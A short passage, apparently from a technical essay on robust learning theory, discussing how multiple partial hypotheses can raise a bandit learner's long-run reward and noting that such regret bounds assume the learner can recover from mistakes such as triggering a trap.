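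This kind of learning can also reduce the performance lost to robustness. Appel and Kosoy point out that several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones. Suppose the designer of the second bandit added the hypothesis that the first arm always yields an average reward of at least 0.6. If that was true, a successful learner would eventually average at least 0.6 instead of 0.4. Adding a hypothesis can raise the agent's long-run reward because each hypothesis comes with its own guarantee, whereas adding a theory to the Bayesian guardrail could only block more actions. Enlarging the credal set within a hypothesis still lowers that hypothesis's guarantee.

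These regret bounds assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. A bandit problem resets every round, and Appel and Kosoy's robust MDPs reset every episode. Kosoy and Pathak's learner enlarges its guess only after Nature produces an outcome outside it, so a learner built on the same principle would start to guard against a trapped arm only after triggering the trap.
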